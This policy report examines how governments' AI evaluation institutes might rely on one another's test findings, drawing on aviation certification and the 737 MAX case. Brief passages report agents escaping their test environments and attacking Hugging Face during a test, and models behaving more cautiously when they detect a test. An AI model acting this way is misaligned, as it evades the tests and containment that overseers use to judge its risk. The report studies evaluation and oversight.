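# Reliance on a lead regulator's findings in international AI oversight

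## Who approves aircraft and who tests AI models

Governments regularly have to decide whether a product designed abroad is safe enough to use at home. A regulator can examine the product itself, or it can give weight to the examination that the regulator in the product's home country has already done. Aviation regulators mostly use the second method. The lead authority is the one whose examination others accept, and relying authorities are those that use its results in their own decisions. A finding is any result the lead authority states, whether a test score, a judgement of risk or a declaration that a design meets a rule.

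Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and these institutes may come to accept one another's findings as aviation regulators do. They would start from a weaker legal position, because an aviation regulator can keep an aircraft out of service until it has seen the evidence it requires, while most AI institutes can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

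### Aircraft

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, an aviation authority has to approve the design. The authority does this by issuing a type certificate, which declares that the design meets the safety rules that apply to it. One certificate covers every aircraft the manufacturer builds to that design, but each aircraft also needs its own certificate showing that it matches the design and is fit to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU.

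The state of design, which is the country with jurisdiction over the organisation responsible for the design, examines an aircraft first. The FAA therefore goes first with a Boeing and EASA with an Airbus. This order is practical because certification runs alongside years of development, and the engineers, drawings and test aircraft are mostly in the home country. The home authority also has legal power over the manufacturer that no foreign authority has, and it stays responsible for the design after the aircraft enters service, when defects come to light and someone has to order repairs.

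Other countries still decide for themselves whether the aircraft may operate there, but many do so through validation, a narrower review of a design that the lead authority has already certified. This makes sense when both authorities apply much the same rules. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Aircraft Certification* (2022), compared the FAA with EASA and found their standards and activities largely similar. GAO attributed this to a 2008 agreement between the United States and the EU, which helped to harmonise the two processes and lets each authority streamline its checks of the other's approvals.

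The two authorities examine designs differently, however. Both let the manufacturer's own employees help determine whether systems and components comply with the rules, and both told GAO that they require those employees to work independently and free from undue pressure. The FAA then checks that the manufacturer's certification package is complete and reviews the compliance decisions in high-risk areas, but it does not usually re-examine their technical basis. EASA's engineers do evaluate the technical basis, choosing what to look at according to risk. EASA also oversees all aspects of how a manufacturer designs an airplane, while the FAA oversees only the manufacturer's work on showing compliance. GAO relied on EASA's own answers for its account of the European process and did not analyse European law independently. A European official who accepts an FAA finding therefore accepts the result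 of a process that EASA would have run differently. Congress asked for the comparison after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

### What it means to test an AI model

No authority issues type certificates for AI models. Instead, government institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these tests as central to the institutes' work and gives cyber, chemical and biological misuse as the typical risks.

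One example of a test for AI models is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, all of them "dual-use", meaning that the answer could help somebody make a useful substance or a harmful one. It is meant to measure uplift, the help that a model gives a novice beyond what that person already knows. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally right about half the time; the best reached about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had recognised as dual-use, which reflects their safeguards rather than their knowledge. These are Scale's own figures, and scores on written questions don't establish that a novice could make anything in a laboratory.

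Scale keeps its test questions private because models learn widely distributed tests, which inflates their scores. Keeping them private makes the result more trustworthy but harder for anyone else to check. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material such as chemical, biological and cyber datasets. Even under that fairly open policy, an authority relying on the evaluation would get the method and the score but not the questions.

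The score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and effort that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's full ability. A model asked to break into a practice computer network may fail with one prompt and no tools, but succeed with a command line, a record of its earlier attempts and a hundred tries. A low score can therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not work hard enough to find it, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

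Evaluators need good access to a model to elicit its capabilities well. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Developers do this because evaluators learn little about whether a model can answer a dangerous question if it refuses. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy site after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, adds that it matters whether evaluators can see a model's internals or only its outputs, and whether they get the model before or after its final tuning.

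Testing methods are least settled for AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*). An evaluator who checks only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking.

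### The institutes and their network

The United Kingdom and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. By October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body or a similar one, including Canada, France, Singapore and the EU. "AI safety institute" is now a loose label, since several of these bodies never had the name and the two oldest have dropped it. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2025. The same year, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, described that change as a pivot away from "safety". By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it is the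 same body and this report still calls it CAISI.

The institutes have shared a forum since 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The forum began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) by the time its members met in Seoul in 2026. AISI notes the change but gives no date or reason. The new name omits "safety", as the new British and American names do, but it is unclear whether the Network had the same motive.

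The Network completed its first guidance document in Seoul. It covers how to choose tests, conduct elicitation, and keep settings and scoring similar enough to compare results from different evaluators. This is a step toward members using one another's findings, but AISI describes no obligation to accept them.

### What each body can block

UK AISI tests unreleased models with their developers' permission. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed that the institute is not a regulator and that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. The committee wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. If UK AISI judged a model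 dangerous and the developer disagreed, the institute could not stop the release.

UK AISI's access to models can also depend on a foreign government. In October the British AI minister announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Trump administration had previously blocked access for testers outside the United States, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The minister also promised stronger protections in the speech, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers. As the Society for Computers and Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Commons committee has recommended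 to ministers a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, but this is not yet law.

CAISI is in much the same position. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and works through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated to fit the administration's priorities. The new agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after release, in classified settings when necessary. Edwards reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. CAISI can test the models developers provide and tell them what it found, but it cannot block a model's release.

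Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 added a second American channel without changing this. Under the order, national security agencies build a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they first release them to selected outside partners. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check for errors. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, as MeriTalk noted in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The administration finalised the framework in August but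 had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A foreign authority would struggle to weigh findings from a classified test under an unpublished framework.

Two bills in Congress would change the American position. In June a House committee advanced one that would write CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The other, introduced on 10 November and then referred to committee, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk reported that developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Even with that exception, this bill comes closest to a type certificate.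 CAISI's leadership did change during the autumn. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information.

The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). These developers have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

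It is less clear how early the Commission can step in. Stan wrote that it can evaluate models before release. In October a Commission official gave a narrower account, reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is still in testing, unless the model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's example was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers unreleased models at all. On any of these readings, a developer can release a model in Europe without prior permission. The Commission has more power after release, when it can, for example, take the model off the market.

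The Commission has used these powers gently so far. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Among other things, it asked how companies use external experts to test their models, which the Act requires for very capable ones. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission always starts with such requests and that formal investigations could follow. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to the Portuguese news site ECO in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

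### Few makers, many users

Most of the most advanced AI models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's legal reach, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a foreign institute with enough skill and computing power can test those models without anyone's consent. To test a closed American model, the institute needs the developer's cooperation and, as UK AISI discovered, the US government's tolerance.

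Skill and computing power are scarce too. The essay *AI Safety Institutes* warned that not every country has the money or expertise to evaluate the latest systems, partly because public bodies must compete with AI companies for the same engineers. Even the Commission began its enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The United States makes most of the closed models, but its institute, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. In aviation, the state of design is the natural lead authority because it usually has the access, legal power and expertise. With AI models, these are spread over at least three places: the United States can open or close access, the EU can order a model off its market, and the UK has the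 better-funded institute.

Most governments whose citizens will use these models can test them only partly or not at all. They can accept another government's findings, check some of them, or decide without any findings. The question is how much weight another government's findings deserve, and on what conditions.

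## What it means to rely on another regulator's finding

Medicines regulators have used one another's work for decades. The World Health Organization's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) describes reliance as a regulator giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment when it reaches its own decision. The relying regulator remains "independent, responsible and accountable" for that decision. If it approves a medicine because a foreign regulator found it safe, and the medicine then harms patients, the relying regulator must answer for the approval. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum cites the same WHO principles in guidance published in February (IMDRF, 2026).

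WHO expects a relying authority to keep enough expertise to judge a foreign assessment, and to publish a list of the authorities it relies on and its criteria for choosing them. It also has to check "sameness", meaning that the product it is reviewing is essentially the one the lead authority examined, and then whether the lead authority's conclusions hold locally, since a drug that keeps well in a cool climate may spoil in a hot one.

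WHO also recommends that regulators rely on the original assessment where possible, although it accepts that they sometimes rely on a decision that was itself based on another regulator's. Suppose one government's AI institute tests a model, a second government accepts the result, and a third relies on the second's acceptance. All three governments appear to agree, but only the first has tested the model.

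### Degrees of reliance

Reliance comes in degrees, depending on how much of the work and judgement the relying authority leaves to someone else.

The lightest degree of reliance is exchanging information, where regulators tell one another what they have found and each decides what to do about it. For instance, more than 100 countries pool reports of suspected drug side effects in a WHO database called VigiBase and use it to check warning signs they have seen at home. No country has to withdraw a drug because another reported a problem.

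A regulator can go further and use another's test data. It accepts that the measurement was sound but draws its own conclusions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a system like this for chemicals, including pharmaceuticals. If a laboratory in one member country follows the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, the other members accept the data, though they don't have to accept the first country's decision about the chemical.

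Regulators can also divide the work. In a joint assessment of a medicine, the manufacturer sends the same application to several regulators at once. One might review manufacturing quality while another reviews the clinical trials. They share their reports and questions, and then each makes its own decision.

AI institutes have tried joint testing on a small scale. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint testing exercises by the Network: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the study found no later published exercise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the United States as having withdrawn from joint testing commitments.

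Institutes could also specialise, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses. One might study how models work internally while another measures how much they help with biological tasks. This would save money, but an institute without a biology team would struggle to judge the quality of its partner's biology results.

The next form of reliance is validation, a narrower review of a product that the lead authority has already approved. Medicines regulators call this an abridged assessment. Australia's regulator uses evaluation reports from Singapore's Health Sciences Authority in this way, according to *From benchmarking to global leadership*. The scope of the review varies a great deal. Singapore's fast route for changes to medicines already on its market requires little more than proof that one of five chosen foreign agencies has approved an identical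 change. EASA's approval of the 737 MAX was also formally a validation, so the term is a poor guide to how thorough a review was.

Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's findings as its own, without further assessment. WHO notes that this usually requires binding legal provisions, and that the two sides must first examine each other's systems and show that they are equivalent, which takes considerable time and resources. An agreement may cover only some kinds of findings. The EU's mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States let regulators rely on each other's inspections, but they do not make an American drug approval valid in the EU. Recognition can also be one-way. Mexico's regulator recognises marketing authorisations from certain foreign authorities without asking them to recognise its own.

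Deference, at the far end, means that an authority accepts a finding without examining the reasons for it. It may look the same as mutual recognition from outside, since in both cases the relying authority does no new assessment of the product, but under mutual recognition somebody has at least examined the other authority. Deference requires no such examination and often no legal change either. For example, a validation team that has approved fifty products from the same lead authority without finding a problem may stop asking questions.

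*Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* covers 20 Latin American and Caribbean regulators, 13 of which either recognise an earlier foreign approval directly or shorten their own review because of it. The paper considers this good practice if the trusted regulator bases its decisions on strong evidence, the relying regulator adapts them to local conditions, and a capable local team can respond when new evidence contradicts the original assessment. Without those conditions, it warns, reliance can become indiscriminate approval of products whose benefit is unknown. A small country might still reasonably defer on a low-risk product because its few experts are needed for more important work, but it should be aware that it is deferring and remains responsible for the result.

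### Similar rules and trusted companies

Reliance is different from equivalence, WHO's term for a strong similarity between two regulatory systems that both sides have established and documented with objective evidence. Countries with equivalent systems can still each examine every product from scratch, and a country can rely on a regulator whose rules differ from its own. WHO considers relying on a different system particularly useful when the relying authority has little capacity, provided that the foreign system's standards are at least as high.

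Regulators with similar rules may still conduct different examinations. A relying authority that compared only the FAA's and EASA's rulebooks would miss how differently the two agencies check a manufacturer's work.

Relying on another regulator is also different from relying on the company. A government that accepts a developer's own safety report is relying on the developer. If it accepts CAISI's evaluation of the same model, it is relying on CAISI, at least for whatever CAISI tested itself. When the lead authority uses the company's data, a foreign authority may mistake the company's result, published under a government's name, for an independent one. It therefore needs to know who ran each test, who chose the settings and who could see the raw output.

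Some trust in the company is unavoidable even in medicine, where WHO relies on manufacturers to confirm that they have sent each regulator the same product and to point out anything they have learned since the first application. Similarly, an AI developer would confirm that the version on sale is the one the institute tested, with the same safeguards and tools. Outsiders would find this hard to check if the model runs only on the developer's own computers.

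### The four layers of an AI finding

"The institute found the model safe" sounds like one finding, but it contains at least four:

1. the measured score;
2. the inference from that score to what the model can do in the real world;
3. the judgement that the resulting risk is acceptable;
4. the decision to permit release.

A relying authority can accept some of these and reject others. Suppose a company develops a model called Heron, and its home country's institute, acting as lead authority, tests whether Heron can break into computer networks. A second country has to decide what to do with the result.

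The lead institute builds 20 practice networks and turns off Heron's safeguards. It gives the model a command line, a fixed computing budget and ten attempts at each network. Heron takes control of six of the 20. The relying authority can check this result without settling any political question. It can ask for the logs, confirm which version of Heron the institute tested, and perhaps rerun the test on two or three of the networks. If everything matches, it has good reason to accept that Heron scored six out of 20 under those conditions.

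**The inference.** The lead institute concludes that Heron could help a criminal with modest skills break into a poorly defended organisation but not a well-defended one. This inference takes more judgement. The practice networks may have been too easy because no security staff were watching them, but Heron might also have succeeded more often with better tools or a hundred attempts. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. The relying authority should therefore put more weight on Heron's six successes than on its 14 failures, and be more sceptical of the claim that Heron could not help a criminal break into a well-defended organisation.

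Models that recognise tests make this inference harder. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this partly as a problem of unequal access to evidence, since a developer may observe how its model behaves both in tests and in ordinary use, while regulators see only the test record. If Heron behaves more cautiously when it detects a test, its score could accurately describe its behaviour in the test and still be a poor guide to its behaviour after release. A second institute that reran the same test would get the same misleading score.

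**The judgement of risk.** Suppose the relying authority accepts both the score and the inference. Both institutes also estimate that releasing Heron would lead to about two extra break-ins a year for every 1,000 poorly defended organisations. The home country has 5,000 such organisations, so it expects ten extra break-ins a year. Its government considers this acceptable because Heron will also help companies find and fix their own weaknesses, and the developer employs thousands of people and pays its taxes there. The second country has 40,000 poorly defended organisations, many of them hospitals and water companies running old software. It expects 80 extra break-ins a year, some of which could put lives at risk, and it gets much less of the economic benefit.

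The second country can reject the lead authority's judgement here without claiming that the testing was bad. Thurnherr (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. She argues that discussion of a harmful event's likelihood and consequences should rest on evidence that institutes can share, while the threshold for acceptable risk may be a political decision that each jurisdiction rightly wants to make for itself.

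Aviation mostly avoids this difficulty because its rules set in advance how safe an aircraft has to be, so a foreign authority with much the same rules has little reason to reconsider how much risk is acceptable. AI has no comparable shared thresholds. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that jurisdictions tend to name the same kinds of evaluation but differ on stating thresholds. Even the evidence for the second layer is thin in these rules. Tests of human uplift, the only kind in the study that measures what a model adds to what its users could already do, appeared just twice in the sample.

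The fourth decision is whether to **permit release**. The home country lets the developer release Heron. The second country could instead limit Heron to vetted security firms for three months while hospitals update their software, or require the developer to block certain requests. It might also reject the risk judgement but still allow the release, because it has no power to stop it or because the developer has already published Heron's weights. For most real models, the developer currently makes this decision, since neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release.

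The OECD's chemicals system shows that countries can routinely accept one another's first layer and keep the other three for themselves. A similar arrangement for AI would need agreed test methods and some way to check that institutes follow them. The Network's best-practice document is an early attempt to agree on test methods.

### Where existing AI agreements stand

The broadest recent agreement is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed on 9 November. In the version the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They recognise that the Network can help make "evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions". They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to set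 up a public repository for them.

This is mainly an exchange of information. Comparable results would make it easier for one institute to use another's test data, but the signatories do not promise to use it. A score in the repository would be of little help without details such as the model version and test settings. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a more demanding system, a jointly maintained registry of which safety claims each institution had audited and with what restrictions.

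The declaration's signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". The word "recognized" lets a national authority adopt a standard that someone else wrote, but does not oblige it to accept a foreign institute's finding that a particular model meets that standard. If many authorities recognised the same standards, their rules would become more alike, and mutual recognition would be easier to negotiate later.

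The Dutch ministry lists nine countries whose leaders signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the Canadian prime minister's office left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but added the company Sakana AI and four civil-society organisations: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. The lists may differ because the declaration remained open to new signatories.

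Neither list includes the United States or China. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not signed either, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The US Treasury Secretary did attend the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but their home government has not agreed to anything in the text. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Governments that think this way may readily share scores but will want to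 judge the risk themselves.

Agreements between pairs of institutes describe cooperation in more detail, but they don't establish mutual recognition either. The United Kingdom and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announces regular exchanges on model capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods. The two countries can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, which would amount to dividing the work. They plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. Here too, the recognition concerns practices and not the results of testing a model.

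The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in July. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), they will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and support compatible international standards for evaluating frontier AI. Myuhng-Joo Kim, the director of the Korean institute, described the institute as a "sherpa" rather than a regulator. An institute like that makes no release decisions that others could recognise, so a mutual recognition agreement with it could cover at most its test results.

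ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reported that a 2026 memorandum between the two countries provides for shared insights into AI capabilities, joint research and staff exchanges. Australia's institute is new, so for some time it will probably learn more from UK AISI than it can offer in return. That may lead it to defer to UK AISI's findings, although working alongside British evaluators is also a good way for Australian staff to learn to question their results.

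Most of these arrangements are at the first degree of reliance, though some have plans that could take them to the second or third. Even the exchange of information has limits. Thurnherr recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and software with the Network by default, but not test results for models that are still unreleased. She worries about leaks and the loss of developers' trust, and suggests that the institutes might share these results with particular allies instead. A relying authority would then be least likely to see the evidence while it could still affect the release.

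Mutual recognition of accreditation could be confused with reliance on another regulator's findings. Accreditation bodies check that laboratories and certifiers are competent, and international mutual recognition arrangements let one country's accreditation count in another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI policies, credits countries whose national accreditation body has signed such an arrangement. These arrangements were not written for government evaluations of frontier models, and a high score on this part of the index does not mean that a country accepts CAISI's or UK AISI's findings.

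### Foreign evaluations under the EU AI Act

The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, so its treatment of foreign findings matters more than most regulators'. Article 39 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows assessment bodies in a non-EU country to do the work of the EU's own authorised bodies if the EU has an agreement with that country. These bodies assess certain high-risk AI systems, such as AI in some medical devices, before the systems go on sale. They do not assess general-purpose models, so Article 39 does not provide a way to recognise foreign assessments of those models.

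Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint experts to do so on its behalf. The experts must be competent and independent of AI providers. The article does not specify whether a foreign government's institute could serve as such an expert. The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not provide for mutual recognition, because none of them gives a foreign institute's evaluation the same legal effect as the Commission's own.

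The Commission can still use a foreign evaluation as evidence. A developer might include one in the documents it submits, or an institute might publish one or send it directly to the Commission. In medicine, WHO considers this kind of reliance legitimate even where the law does not explicitly provide for it, as long as the law does not rule it out.

The Commission may evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alarming result from UK AISI could give it a reason to start an evaluation, while a reassuring one could lead its small evaluation unit to spend its time on a different model. In the second case, the Commission would be relying quite heavily on UK AISI, but no European evaluation, and perhaps no published decision, would show this.

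## What happened to deference over the 737 MAX

The FAA and EASA both approved the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. EASA's approval was a validation. Its engineers examined several parts of the design themselves but did not look closely at a new flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. In effect, EASA had deferred to the FAA on MCAS without realising it, and the FAA had left much of the work to Boeing.

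### What MCAS did

The MAX is the fourth generation of an aircraft that first flew in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines, among other changes, and the new design risked breaking US rules on how an airliner must handle in certain manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software in the flight control computer. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) rose too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

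According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the aircraft needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules, but it can fly and land safely without it. The danger was that MCAS might push the nose down at the wrong moment. MCAS acted on the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed on 10 March 2019, the left sensor showed 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off while the right one showed 15.3. The flight recorder logged four automatic nose-down commands as the crew tried to bring the nose back up. A false reading from one sensor had also triggered MCAS on the Lion Air flight that crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018.

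Boeing expected pilots to cope with such a failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), from an international review that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, explains why. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move a little over one degree in that time, which Boeing did not expect to cause a problem. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The reviewers found no studies that supported the guidance, and they cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer.

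MCAS also changed during development. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low-speed flight after the aircraft behaved unacceptably in tests as it approached a stall. Christopher Hart, who chaired the review, wrote that a relatively benign system had become a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not update its certification plans or some of its safety documents to describe the extension.

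### What the FAA knew

Hart is a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board. His team had 28 other members, from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. The FAA asked the team to examine the flight control system, not to judge whether the aircraft should fly again. The team spent two weeks reviewing compliance documents held by Boeing, which gave several relying authorities an unusually close look at the lead authority's work. The team submitted 12 main recommendations in October 2019, and its members did not have to agree on all of them.

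The team found that Boeing kept the details of its hazard analysis in internal documents and sent the FAA a summary. The summary arrived only when the aircraft was nearly ready for official FAA flight tests, which the team considered much too late for the FAA to influence the design of MCAS. Because Boeing was amending the certificate of an older 737, many of its submissions were revisions of older documents, and its description of MCAS was scattered across several submissions. Some FAA staff may have heard about MCAS in briefings, but the team concluded that the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the certification documents which signals fed MCAS or how far it could move the stabiliser.

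A summary could also hide important assumptions. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", a step below "hazardous" and two below "catastrophic", and this rating allowed a less rigorous analysis. For a less common range of flight conditions it used the "hazardous" rating, which meant that the probability could be no higher than one in 10 million per flight hour. To meet that limit, Boeing's safety assessment multiplied the probability of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in that range at the time:

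failure probability × 1/1,000 ≤ 1/10,000,000

The failure itself could therefore happen as often as once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the limit. The reviewers thought the FAA had intended the one-in-1,000 figure for choosing flight tests, not for this kind of calculation. An official who saw only that the design had met the requirement would not have known that the result depended on that figure.

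The FAA had also delegated much of the examination. GAO reported that the FAA typically leaves at least 90% of compliance decisions on large passenger aircraft to the manufacturer's staff. On the MAX, the FAA initially let Boeing's certification unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show compliance, and delegated more as the project went on. FAA staff at first kept the system safety documents relating to MCAS for themselves but later delegated those too.

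Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the authority stays engaged. It criticised the FAA for having too few people to stay engaged. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 staff, only 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. Some were new, with limited experience of judging whether aircraft are safe. Comparing 45 with 1,500 somewhat exaggerates the problem, because Boeing's staff did most of the certification work and the FAA's mainly supervised it. But the FAA's engineers also had to make the decisions the agency had not delegated.

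Boeing's certification staff were not always free to make up for this. The team found signs of undue pressure on them, and an earlier round of FAA interviews had led to a formal finding on the subject. Boeing's procedures also called for them to try to settle a problem inside the company before taking it to the FAA's experts.

The team concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS" but knew too little to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The team believed that if technical staff had understood the details, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on Boeing's novel use of the stabiliser. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise and lower the nose. The team had the benefit of hindsight, but the steps it describes were ones the FAA ordinarily took for other new features.

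The US Justice Department made the more serious allegation, summarised by GAO, that Boeing employees had lied to the FAA about MCAS, partly to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots, and had removed mentions of it from the aircraft's manual. In January 2021, Boeing entered into a deferred prosecution agreement worth about $2.5 billion. In March 2022, a jury acquitted the one employee who stood trial. The review team confirmed that somebody had decided to take MCAS out of the draft pilots' operating manual, and that the FAA board responsible for training was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. For a foreign authority, it made little practical difference whether the FAA had been deceived or had overlooked what it was sent, because in both cases the FAA's approval rested on an incomplete understanding of MCAS.

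### What EASA could see

EASA validated the MAX under procedures agreed with the FAA, which focused its work on new technology, difficult compliance questions and differences between American and European rules. Its engineers therefore concentrated on the new engines, the electronically controlled wing spoilers and the cockpit displays. They also looked at cybersecurity, wiring, wheel and tyre failures and the handling of false airspeed readings. MCAS was new and turned out to be critical, but EASA wrote that it had not been adequately informed of either fact.

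EASA therefore relied on the FAA and Boeing both for findings it accepted without checking and for information about what was new, which it used in part to choose which findings to check. The FAA could hardly have warned EASA about details that its own technical staff did not understand. This kind of validation can catch a mistake in an area the lead authority considers important, but it is much less likely to reveal that the authority has misjudged which areas are important.

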